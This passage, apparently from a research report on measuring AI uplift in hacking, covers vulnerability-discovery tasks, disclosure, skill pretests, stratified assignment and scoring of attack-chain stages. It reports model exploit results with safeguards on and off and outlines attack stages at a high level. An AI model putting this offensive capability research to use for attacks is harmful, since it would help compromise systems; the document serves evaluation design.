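*CyberGym* compares success rates on flaws from before and after each model's cutoff, and argues that success depends on complex reasoning rather than retrieving memorised code. As with retired and new CTF challenges, the older and newer flaws may differ in difficulty, which can distort the comparison, so testing only on newer flaws is more convincing. All 21 Windows flaws came after the cutoffs of every model tested, so memorised solutions can't explain the models' successes.

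### Three ways to test novel vulnerabilities

Researchers can plant a flaw in real software, use a flaw that someone has found but not made public, or ask participants to search current software for new ones.

| Task | Ground truth | Realism | Luck | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Known in advance | Real software, artificial flaw | Limited, because everyone has the same target | None for the planted flaw |
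| Found but not public | Known in advance | Real software and flaw | Limited, but a patch or leak could spoil the task | Report the flaw before the trial |
| Search of current software | Unknown until someone finds a flaw | Closest to a real search | Large | Check and report every new flaw |

*CWE-bench* (2026) plants flaws in real software for 250 tasks in which agents find and repair them. The researchers keep 150 tasks private so that no solutions appear online. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *ZeroDayBench* (2026) takes 22 critical flaws from real programs and puts them into different ones. This makes the flaws more realistic, though a model may recognise the original. Participants in either kind of task could also download the official version of the program and compare it with the trial's copy to find the changes. Researchers can prevent this by blocking downloads or making many harmless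 changes as well.

A cheaper substitute for a novel vulnerability is a known flaw that participants must rediscover with all information about it hidden. In *CyberGym*, an agent using GPT-4.1 rediscovered 5 of 142 flaws that became public after the model's cutoff. A human trial would also have to stop participants from looking up the flaw or its patch.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on five private tasks, including flaws they had reported to the makers but which were still unpatched. The best system averaged 0.60 out of 1 on the attack tasks. Three other systems succeeded at 77% to 96% of attacks on 209 published flaws. The difference in results doesn't show that novelty made the private tasks harder, because the systems and scoring differed and the researchers chose private tasks in their own areas of expertise. They withheld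 details of the unpatched flaws.

A human trial with unpublished flaws has an additional risk because every participant learns how to attack software that is still in use. In a trial with 100 participants, any of them could leak the details or paste them into a chatbot run by another company. Such flaws are therefore better suited to a small trial with vetted professionals and an AI system that the researchers control.

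Searching current software for flaws is the most realistic task but gives the least precise results. Someone who finds nothing may lack skill, or may have chosen a program with no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed. Even if AI doubled the share of people who find a flaw from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 435 people in each arm for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The search can also be too hard for anyone. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in July when asked to find a new flaw in some of the internet's most important software and use it to run code remotely. This result is already out of date because it predates OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

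### Disclosing what participants find

Participants may find new flaws even when the trial is about known ones. According to *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI-generated media, while working on a benchmark of known flaws. Any trial that uses real software therefore needs a plan for disclosing new flaws.

Before the trial, participants should agree to report any new vulnerability they find to the researchers and keep it secret. The researchers then have to confirm that it is real and disclose it privately. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits do this for open-source projects. They reproduce findings, remove duplicates and reassess severity before reporting, and the project's maintainers decide how to handle disclosure. An early patch may spoil a task for later participants,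 but researchers should not delay a report to prevent that.

Careless reporting wastes maintainers' time. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, says in The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates.

### Counting findings

The number of reports in each arm is a poor measure of uplift because AI can produce many plausible reports with little effort. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave three models the same three software projects. The models produced 446 findings, but only 121 remained after Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and flaws that attackers couldn't reach. The models rated 55 of these as High or Critical, and testing confirmed that severity for 31.

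Suppose the AI arm of a trial submits 100 reports and the control arm submits 30. If checking confirms 27% of the AI arm's reports, as in Echo's test, and 80% of the control arm's, the AI arm's lead falls from 70 reports to 3 confirmed flaws (27 versus 24).

If 20 people independently find the same flaw, researchers should count 20 successes when comparing success rates, but only one flaw when estimating how many new flaws AI would help attackers find. Only one of Echo's 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, so letting participants choose between models could increase the number of distinct flaws they find.

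Even a count of confirmed flaws doesn't measure how many of them attackers will use. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by the company VulnCheck. VulnCheck also found that flaws discovered with AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

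### Scoring discovery and exploitation separately

A model can be good at triggering flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. On the 21 Windows flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 15 of them, and Claude Mythos Preview did so using 18. But Mythos Preview turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, while Opus 4.8 produced none. A trial that counted only crashes would make the two models look similar.

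Scoring discovery and exploitation separately also requires a fair starting point for the exploitation task. Suppose 10 of 50 people find a flaw without AI and 30 of 50 find it with AI. The 10 are probably more skilled on average, so they may exploit the flaw at a higher rate than the 30 even if AI helps with exploitation. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting everyone on the exploitation task with an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues gave models such inputs.

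### What models could do in 2026

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The table shows these results alongside those of other tests. In all of these tests, the models worked without human participants.

| Test | Model | Result |
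|---|---|---|
| 898 known flaws, security protections off (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 157 exploits |
| Same test | GPT-5.5 | 120 exploits |
| 41 known V8 flaws (Cheng and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 exploits that could run any code |
| 18 recently patched Firefox flaws (Xiao and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 exploits |
| 21 recently patched Windows flaws (Xiao and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 exploits that gave full control |

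When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks from the first test with standard protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. With OpenAI's usual misuse filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit under the default prompt. A human trial with protections and filters off would therefore measure something quite different from what a typical user could do to a well-configured machine.

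The Firefox results show how much AI could shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas fixes took a median of 19 days to go from Firefox's public code to a release. The researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

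In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for new flaws in Linux. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that agents identified 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724. The agents then used 948 distinct flaws to build 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw, not counting the work of staff who built the system and reviewed its results.

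This is much stronger evidence of what AI can find than the zero on CatastropheBench, though the Linux exploits need an account on the machine, while CatastropheBench requires an attack from outside. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion.

### AISI's cloud test

Some novel weaknesses exist only in one organisation's systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's tests of models on the staging version of its own research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that researchers should not see. One model found a five-step route to other users' work for less than £150 in tokens.

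AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. But the test had no control arm, so nobody knows whether a professional with several days to look would have found it. AISI also asked models to review the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or unusable, and checking them took more staff time than either of the other methods did.

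Besides its realism, a staging system has two advantages for a trial with professionals. Participants can't look up a patch or exploit for the organisation's own mistakes, and disclosure is simpler because the researchers usually only have to tell the system's owner. The main disadvantage is that the results may depend heavily on how one organisation set up its systems.

### Tasks for novices and professionals

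For novices, the most useful task is usually exploiting a known flaw on an unpatched machine. If public exploits are available, the trial measures whether AI helps participants find the right one and get it to work. Without them, it measures whether AI lets novices attack before more skilled people have published an exploit.

Xiao and colleagues argue that one person with no specialist skills can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their results make this plausible but do not test it, because specialists prepared the files and tools and ran the models with safeguards off. Researchers running a novice trial should leave that preparation to the participants or state clearly that they did it themselves.

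Finding novel flaws is usually too hard for novices using a chatbot, though it may be a reasonable task if they can direct agents. Aguirre and colleagues included vulnerability discovery in RAND's trial, but low completion rates on the harder chains make uplift in this work hard to measure.

Trials with professionals need tasks that participants can't finish by copying a public exploit. Planted flaws are best for measuring discovery because every participant looks for the same flaw. Recently patched flaws are better for measuring exploitation. Exploitation trials should include time as an outcome, since many professionals could eventually succeed without AI.

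A trial should also let professionals attempt things they could not do before. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used AI to find several Linux flaws of a kind he had never found before. This is only one expert's experience, and it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved without AI. But a trial that measured only how quickly professionals complete familiar tasks would miss such a benefit.

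## Measuring hacking skill and grouping participants

Researchers who plan different tasks for novices and professionals first have to determine which group each participant belongs to. They also need skill scores to see which participants benefit from AI, because an average uplift can hide differences between them. In a small trial, random assignment can put more of the skilled people in one arm, and researchers need the scores to prevent this.

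Researchers should measure skill before randomly assigning participants to groups. Moneva, Ruiter and Meinsma (2024), in *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency*, had 69 computing students at a Dutch university spend an hour trying to deface a test website, then asked them about their hacking experience and IT skills. Students with more expertise seemed to hack more efficiently, with fewer repeated or backward steps. Asking afterwards was reasonable because the study didn't compare students with and without AI.

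Participants who have just broken into a server with a chatbot's help may rate their own skill higher than they would have before the task. If this moves some beginners in the AI arm into the "expert" group, but nobody in the control arm, the trial will compare real experts without AI to a mix of experts and beginners with it, and AI will seem to make experts worse.

### Six ways to measure skill

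| Measure | What it can predict | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Broad differences, such as beginner or working professional | People understand "intermediate" differently, and may exaggerate to get into a paid study |
| Job title | Familiarity with workplace tools and procedures | A security analyst may never have attacked anything |
| Certificate | Ability to do what the exam required | It may be out of date, and many self-taught hackers never take the exam |
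| Competition record | Skill at similar puzzles | Teammates or AI may have done the work |
| Knowledge quiz | Understanding of concepts and commands | People can guess answers, or know the theory but fail in practice |
| Timed practical pretest | Performance on similar tasks | It takes hours, and may cover only one kind of hacking |

In *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games*, Švábenský and Vykopal (2017) compared self-ratings with scores on a short quiz. Before playing one of two hacking games, 67 students and professionals rated their experience with three common tools on a four-step scale. The ratings explained less than 7% of the variation in quiz scores, a statistically insignificant amount. Švábenský and Vykopal doubt that a larger sample would change this, although a sample of about 110 people would have an 80% chance of a significant result if the ratings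 really explained 7%. Even then, the ratings would be a poor guide to any one person's skill.

The quiz predicted scores better in the first game. Five questions explained 17% of the variation, or 31% when players also rated their confidence in each answer. The ratings showed that eight players had guessed at least one correct answer and seven were sure of at least one wrong one. In the second game, a similar quiz did not significantly predict scores, probably because it was too easy. Of the 20 players, 16 got at least three of the four questions right.

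Even the better result leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, so a short quiz can't reliably sort individuals. It can still save money by reducing the number of participants a trial needs. If a score explains 31% of the variation in a trial's outcome, adjusting for it gives the same precision with about 31% fewer people, or 138 instead of 200.

Researchers have also developed longer scales. *The Security Expertise Assessment Measure (SEAM)* (Giboney, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2016) presents a test of hacking concepts that distinguished security experts from students. That is much easier than ranking people within each group, which a trial may also need to do. *Building and Validating a Scale for Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy* (Votipka, Abrokwa and Mazurek, 2020) uses self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task, as a proxy for skill. Its scale is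 about writing secure software, so researchers would have to check whether it predicts success at attacking systems.

GAMBiT, the experiment in which security professionals attacked a simulated company network for two days, provides evidence on certificates and practical tests as measures of skill. Candidates filled in a screening questionnaire on their years and type of experience, team size, preferred operating system and length of campaigns (IARPA, 2025). *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) reports that 61 of the 269 candidates screened qualified. Participants with the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate, which has a practical exam, got further in the experiment than those without it (p = 0.002). Scores on a custom CTF test had a correlation of 0.344 with progress and explained 5.2% of the variation in progress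 beyond what the certificate explained.

These figures probably understate how well the test would work on a group of mixed skill. The 61 had already passed the screening, which removed most of the weak candidates whose results would have been easiest to predict.

A measure may also predict one outcome but not another. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, split participants into an open and an expert division, and expected a participant's division to predict how fast they progressed. Kim and colleagues found no link between participants' division and their choice of techniques. Division may still predict speed of progress, because two people can use the same techniques with very different success.

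Competition records are also hard to interpret. At the William & Mary competition, Tang and colleagues found that eight of the ten highest-scoring participants had entered no more than two earlier competitions. However, 36 of the 41 participants had entered four or fewer, so there were few experienced competitors to compare them with. One participant with only one earlier competition scored 60% of a three-person team's points, so a team's rank can be a poor measure of each member's skill.

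For most trials, the best measure of skill is a practical pretest without AI, using tasks that resemble the trial tasks but don't reveal how to solve them. A quiz is an easy way to screen applicants before the pretest.

### Turning a pretest into a score

The item response method that estimates a challenge's difficulty can also estimate a person's skill from the challenges they solve. The one-parameter version is:

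P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill and b is the challenge's difficulty, on the same scale. If θ equals b, the person has a 50% chance of solving the challenge. If θ is one unit higher than b, the chance is 73%.

Suppose three challenges have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, as estimated in a pilot study. A participant solves the first two and fails the third. The table shows how likely each result would be at three possible skill levels.

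| Challenge | Result | If θ = 0 | If θ = 0.8 | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1) | Solved | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Medium (b = 0) | Solved | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Hard (b = 1) | Not solved | 73% | 55% | 27% |
| All three results together | | 27% | 33% | 23% |

Each value in the last row is the product of the three chances above it. The product is highest when θ is about 0.8, so that is the estimate of the participant's skill. But the other two levels are almost as likely to produce these results, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.4. If researchers put everyone above 0 in the higher band, there is roughly a one in four chance that this participant belongs in the lower one. If the pretest had seven challenges at each difficulty and the participant solved 14 of the 21, the estimate would still be 0.8, but the interval would narrow to about −0.2 to 1.8 and the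 chance of putting the participant in the wrong band would fall to about 5%. That pretest would take three and a half hours at 10 minutes per challenge.

In this model, anyone who solves two of the three challenges gets the same estimate, whichever two they are. If someone solves the hard challenge but fails the easy one, researchers should check for a copied flag or a faulty task. Someone who solves every challenge has no finite estimate, because raising θ always improves the fit. The pretest therefore needs some challenges that even the best participants will probably fail, or researchers must add an assumption about the usual range of skill to the model.

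Multiple-choice quizzes need a more complex model. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) describes one with a term for guessing and another for how sharply a question separates weaker from stronger people. If people who don't know the answer guess among four options, someone whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, rather than 50%.

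### Assigning people within skill bands

In stratified assignment, researchers make a separate random draw within each skill band, so that both arms contain the same mix of skill. In an invented trial with 240 people, it works like this:

1. Everyone takes the pretest before anyone learns which arm they are in.
2. The researchers rank the scores and divide the participants into three bands of 80, using a rule they wrote down in advance.
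3. Within each band, a computer puts 40 people in each arm at random.
4. After the trial, the researchers subtract the control arm's success rate from the AI arm's to get the uplift in each band.
5. They test whether the uplift differs between bands.

| Skill band | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 points | 3 to 37 points |
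| Middle | 14 of 40 (35%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 15 points | −6 to 36 points |
| High | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 5 points | −15 to 25 points |

The average uplift is about 13 points, with an interval from 2 to 25. Only the low band's result is significant, but AI may have helped the low and high bands equally, because the difference between their uplifts is 15 points with an interval from −11 to 41. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, a trial would need about 240 people in each arm of each band, or nearly 1,000 people in the low and high bands alone.

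Dividing participants into more skill bands leaves fewer people in each. Schachner and Wachter compared a single novice with a group of other players. For one challenge, that group's solve rates came from four beginners and three advanced players, and only one of the advanced players had a solution time. Researchers can avoid bands in the analysis by estimating how uplift changes with each extra point of skill. This uses the scores more fully, but it may mislead if uplift is highest in the middle of the range.

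### How misclassified participants hide differences

Suppose AI truly adds 20 points for novices and 4 for experts. If some people in each band belong in the other, each band's measured uplift will be a mixture of the two.

| Share of each band misclassified | Uplift in novice band | Uplift in expert band | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| 10% | 18.4 points | 5.6 points | 12.8 points |
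| 20% | 16.8 points | 7.2 points | 9.6 points |
| 30% | 15.2 points | 8.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 50% | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |

The average uplift is 12 points in every row, so a poor measure of skill doesn't bias the overall result if researchers randomise properly. But detecting a difference of 9.6 points instead of 16 takes about 2.8 times as many people. When a trial sorts people by self-report, finding no difference in uplift between novices and experts is therefore weak evidence that AI helps them equally. The reverse-engineering trial used self-described novices and experts, so the true difference in uplift between them may be larger than it measured.

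### Skill with AI

Some people are good at hacking but poor at using AI, and others are the opposite, so Tang and colleagues scored the two skills separately. They combined participants' ratings of how well they knew different kinds of CTF challenge into a security score. They rated a participant's AI expertise as high if the participant had already solved more than five security challenges with AI.

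Participants with high expertise in both security and AI generally scored best. Among those with low security expertise but high AI expertise, 64% had intermediate to high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Among those with low expertise in both, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three people had high security expertise but low AI expertise, and two of them solved at most one challenge.

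Three people are too few to support any conclusion about that group, and the percentages don't fit the study's table of participants. Of the 41 participants, the table lists 22 with low security expertise and 22 with low AI expertise. If only three people were high in security and low in AI, then 19 were low in both, and only three were low in security and high in AI. But 64% of three is not a whole number of people. The percentages would fit 7 and 10 people out of 11, so the researchers may have grouped participants differently for this comparison.

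The chat logs are better evidence that skill with AI matters. People with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for people with less. The less expert users also received 91% of the refusals. One participant asked outright for a target's social security number. If this pattern holds generally, safeguards reduce uplift mostly for people who are new to AI, and a trial's result will depend on how many of them it recruits.

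To keep hacking experience from affecting the AI score, researchers could ask participants to use a chatbot to solve an unfamiliar problem outside security, such as repairing a broken program they did not write.

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to deal with differences in AI skill: selecting participants by proficiency, stratifying on earlier experience, training everyone first, or adjusting for AI skill in the analysis. Training is probably the simplest, but the result applies only to people with similar training. Stratifying on both hacking and AI skill quickly makes the groups small. Three bands of hacking skill and two of AI skill would divide 240 people into six groups, with about 20 people in each arm of each group. That is enough to balance the arms but far too few for a useful estimate of uplift in each group.

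### Whether AI levels differences in skill

If AI helps novices more than experts, it narrows the gap between them, an effect often called levelling. In the invented trial of 240 people, the high band's success rate was 60 percentage points above the low band's without AI and 45 points above with AI. This 15-point narrowing is also the difference between the two bands' uplifts, so evidence for levelling is exactly as uncertain as evidence that uplift differs by skill.

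The trials by Meta and RAND and the reverse-engineering study all tend to suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, while the NeuroGrid competition suggests that AI widens it. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. If AI tripled everyone's odds of success, it would in that sense help novices and experts equally, but their success rates could still rise by different amounts depending on how hard the tasks were.

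| Task | Novices, without and with AI | Experts, without and with AI | Gap, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 25% and 50% | 75% and 90% | 50 and 40 points |
| Harder | 10% and 25% | 25% and 50% | 15 and 25 points |

The same AI narrows the gap between the groups on the easier task and widens it on the harder one. With only one task, researchers can't tell whether a change in the gap comes from the task's difficulty or from a real difference in how much AI helps each group. They should therefore test both groups on tasks of several difficulties and compare changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

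The chat logs that Tang and colleagues analysed also suggest that levelling may be weaker on harder challenges, where people with little security knowledge tended to keep following a wrong approach. Levelling by chatbots therefore seems plausible on simple tasks, but it may not extend to difficult attacks.

### Novices who have never used AI

People who have never hacked are still easy to find, but people who have also never used AI are becoming rare. Of the 41 participants at William & Mary, 17 had never entered a CTF competition, but only five had never solved a security challenge with AI. The participants had volunteered for a study of AI assistance, so these proportions are probably different in the general population.

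It makes more sense to define novices by their hacking skill, and record their experience with AI separately, than to require that they have never used AI. If only 5% of applicants met that requirement, researchers would have to screen 2,000 to find 100. Those 100 might also be unusual in other ways, such as having little interest in computers, which would make them poor stand-ins for would-be attackers.

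Including regular AI users also changes what the control arm measures. Suppose they succeed 30% of the time with AI but 10% without it, because they never learned to solve technical problems by searching the web and reading manuals. Similar people who learned without AI might succeed 15% of the time without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points if the question is how much regular users would lose without AI, but 15 points if the question is how much AI has added to what people could do before it existed.

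One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted studies to separate how well people use AI now from how well they might use it after a few years of practice. A trial could approximate that practice by adding a group that trains with AI for several weeks before the hacking task. The training should not involve hacking, or the researchers won't know whether skill with AI or skill at hacking made the difference.

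## Scoring partial progress along an attack chain

Participants of similar skill can progress very different distances through an attack before time runs out. If a trial records only who finished, someone who took over three of four machines gets the same score as someone who never got in. When almost nobody finishes, as on RAND's harder chains, this scoring misses most of what the trial could have measured. Researchers can instead divide the attack into stages and score each one, as AISI did on its 32-step range.

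### Dividing an attack into stages

Researchers can borrow stages from two existing frameworks, both meant mainly for defenders. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were concerned with well-resourced attackers who run intrusion campaigns over several years. The three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose "kill chain" has seven ordered stages:

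1. Reconnaissance: study the target.
2. Weaponization: prepare the malicious file or code.
3. Delivery: get it to the target.
4. Exploitation: use a flaw to run it.
5. Installation: secure a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: send instructions to the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: steal, change or destroy what the attacker came for.

The order helps defenders look for the earliest point at which they could stop an intrusion.

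MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started its ATT&CK framework in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders already inside a network. ATT&CK lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as obtaining passwords, and many techniques for achieving each one. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion may not include all of them.

Neither framework can be used for scoring as it stands, because weaponization happens on the attacker's own machine and may leave nothing on the target to check, and an attacker may use the same ATT&CK tactic several times in one intrusion. Designers therefore need stages that a program can verify, such as running a command on the web server, becoming its administrator, logging in to the database server and copying planted customer records. They can then label each stage with the matching ATT&CK tactic,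 which makes trials easier to compare. Counting the techniques a participant used is a poor substitute, because it gives credit for techniques that did not advance the attack.

### What a partial score can detect

Suppose an attack has four stages. Without AI, people have a 30% chance of completing the first. Those who complete it have a 50% chance at the second, then 20% at the third and 10% at the fourth. The chance of completing all four is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. The expected number of stages completed is the sum of the overall chances of completing each one, or 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.003 = 0.483.

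If AI doubles the chance of completing the first stage and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing the attack rises to 0.006 and the expected number of stages completed rises to 0.966. In a trial with 100 people in each arm, there is a 41% chance that nobody finishes the attack in either arm. But the control arm would complete about 48 stages in total and the AI arm about 97. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the trial would need about 7,800 people in each arm if it compared completed attacks, but only about 55 if it compared the average number of stages completed.

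The partial score is far less useful if AI helps later in the chain.

| Stage whose chance AI doubles | Chance of finishing | Expected stages | People needed in each arm to detect the change in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.483 | |
| First | 0.6% | 0.966 | about 55 |
| Second | 0.6% | 0.666 | about 420 |
| Third | 0.6% | 0.516 | about 11,000 |
| Fourth | 0.6% | 0.486 | about 1.2 million |

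Doubling the chance of passing any one stage doubles the number of completed attacks, but the average number of stages completed hardly changes if AI helps only at the end. For the last two stages, a trial would need fewer people to detect the difference in completed attacks than the difference in average stages completed. A trial that finds no change in the average is therefore very weak evidence that AI doesn't help with the final stages.

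### Choosing a scoring rule

| Rule | What it records | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest stage | The most advanced position a participant reached | Whether they completed or skipped the earlier stages |
| Number of stages | How many stages they completed | Which ones, and whether a shortcut made some unnecessary |
| Weighted points | Stages, with more credit for harder or more important ones | How far the result depends on the designer's weights |
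| Conditional success | The share of people reaching a stage who complete it | How many reached it, and how they differ between arms |

Suppose a participant finds the database password in a public file and logs in without touching the web server. That person has reached the third stage but completed only one. Someone who takes over the web server and then gets stuck has completed two. Counting completed stages ranks the second person higher, although the first is closer to the customer records.

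The weight given to each stage can reverse a trial's result. Suppose each arm has 100 people. With AI, 60 complete an easy stage and 5 complete a hard one, compared with 40 and 10 without AI. If each stage is worth one point, the AI arm leads 65 to 50. If the hard stage is worth five points, the control arm leads 90 to 85. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before the trial and publish the results for each stage as well.

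Alternative routes can cause large errors in estimates based on milestone success rates, even on tasks that seem to have a natural order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on ten multi-step tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. It started the agents at each milestone, multiplied the success rates, and compared the result with complete runs. When a complete run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. The paper deliberately used sequential tasks, so the error could be larger for a network with many ways in.

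Researchers should usually define stages by the access a participant gains rather than the method they use, and record skipped stages separately. They also have to check that the progress is the participant's own. When RAND retested its challenges with agents, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

### Why later stages are hard to compare

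If AI helps weaker participants reach a later stage, the people who reach it in the two arms no longer match in skill, so comparing only those people is misleading. Comparing exploitation rates only among people who found a flaw has the same problem.

Suppose each arm has 20 strong and 80 weaker participants. All the strong participants complete the first stage with or without AI, while AI raises the number of weaker participants who complete it from 10 to 40. AI doesn't change the chance of completing the second stage, which is 70% for strong participants who reach it and 10% for weaker ones.

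| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the second stage | 20 strong, 10 weaker | 20 strong, 40 weaker |
| Complete it | 14 strong, 1 weaker | 14 strong, 4 weaker |
| Success among those who reached it | 15 of 30 (50%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Success among everyone in the arm | 15 of 100 (15%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

AI appears to reduce success at the second stage by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect there. The last row is a fair comparison because it includes everyone the researchers randomised. It correctly shows that AI helped slightly more people complete both stages, but it doesn't show at which stage AI helped.

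The example also shows why doubling success at the first stage may not double completed attacks. The worked chain was based on the assumption that the extra people who completed the first stage because of AI would do as well at later stages as everyone else. In this example, AI doubles the number who complete the first stage but raises the number who complete the second by only a fifth.

Adjusting for pretest scores reduces this problem, but no pretest captures every relevant difference. The bias can also run the other way. If people with AI reach the second stage sooner, they have more time left to complete it, so AI may seem to help with the second stage when it only saved time on the first.

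### Starting everyone from a prepared position

As with exploitation tasks, researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving every participant a fresh copy of the network at each stage, with the access and information they would have had after completing the earlier stages. In the worked chain, if everyone had the same chances from a prepared start, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% on the fourth stage would take about 200 people in each arm instead of 1.2 million.

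A prepared starting position may not resemble the one a participant would have reached. Someone who has spent five hours on a network knows its layout and which passwords failed, but may also be tired, have triggered alarms or have missed something important. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study similar tests of AI agents. To draw conclusions about deployed agents, they have to assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states agents actually reach. They call this the transport assumption, and the tests themselves don't check it. In a human trial, researchers could check it roughly by having some participants attempt the whole chain, or by copying the positions that earlier participants reached instead of writing ideal ones.

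Multiplying the success rates measured from prepared positions can also badly underestimate how many people would complete the whole chain when the same people succeed at every stage. Suppose a chain has two stages, and half the participants can complete both while the other half can complete neither. Each stage has a success rate of 50%, so multiplying gives 25%, but 50% would complete the chain. Researchers can reduce this error by multiplying the rates within groups of similar skill and then averaging across the groups.

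An agent's chance of finishing an attack chain also depends on whether it loses its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then under their assumptions these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the results support the same claim for only 10 attempts. A hacker who loses all access when a defender notices them is closer to the first case, and one who can keep guessing passwords from a secure foothold is closer to the second.

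### Why novices gained most on the first questions

In RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of the attack chains. They interpret this as "onboarding", in which AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a general boost on every task.

That is plausible, since a beginner who doesn't know which tool to open may gain a lot from a chatbot. But the same pattern could appear if AI helped equally at every stage. If AI made participants in the worked chain 1.2 times as likely to complete each stage they reached, the share of all participants completing each stage would rise by 6.0, 6.6, 2.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The last increase is small because few people reach the final stage. Questions about early stages may also be closer to textbook examples, which chatbots answer well, and later requests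 may trigger more refusals.

A trial could test the onboarding explanation by randomly assigning novices to four groups:

- no AI
- AI throughout
- AI for the first question only
- no AI, but the answer to the first question

If nearly as many people complete the later stages with AI on the first question alone as with AI throughout, the onboarding explanation is probably right. If giving people the answer to that question works as well, they benefited from the head start or the encouragement, not from anything the AI taught them. To isolate motivation, researchers could also pay some participants to keep trying and see whether the uplift shrinks. They should always compare everyone assigned to each group to avoid the selection problem.

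If AI mainly gets beginners started, it could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, even if few of them finish. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent ones. However, unlike the chatbots in this trial, an agent that completes the whole chain could also remove the later obstacles.

### From stage results to estimates of risk

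Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis estimates which stages of an attack take the most resources. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the time and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The estimates were for an expert of average skill at Google doing the work. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

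Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%, while installation took only 3%. On these averages, halving the resources needed for weaponization would cut the total by about 18%, while halving those for installation would cut it by less than 2%. A large uplift in a trial may therefore matter little if it occurs at a stage that takes few resources. Trials that give participants a known flaw and ready-made tools may also leave out much of the most resource-intensive work.

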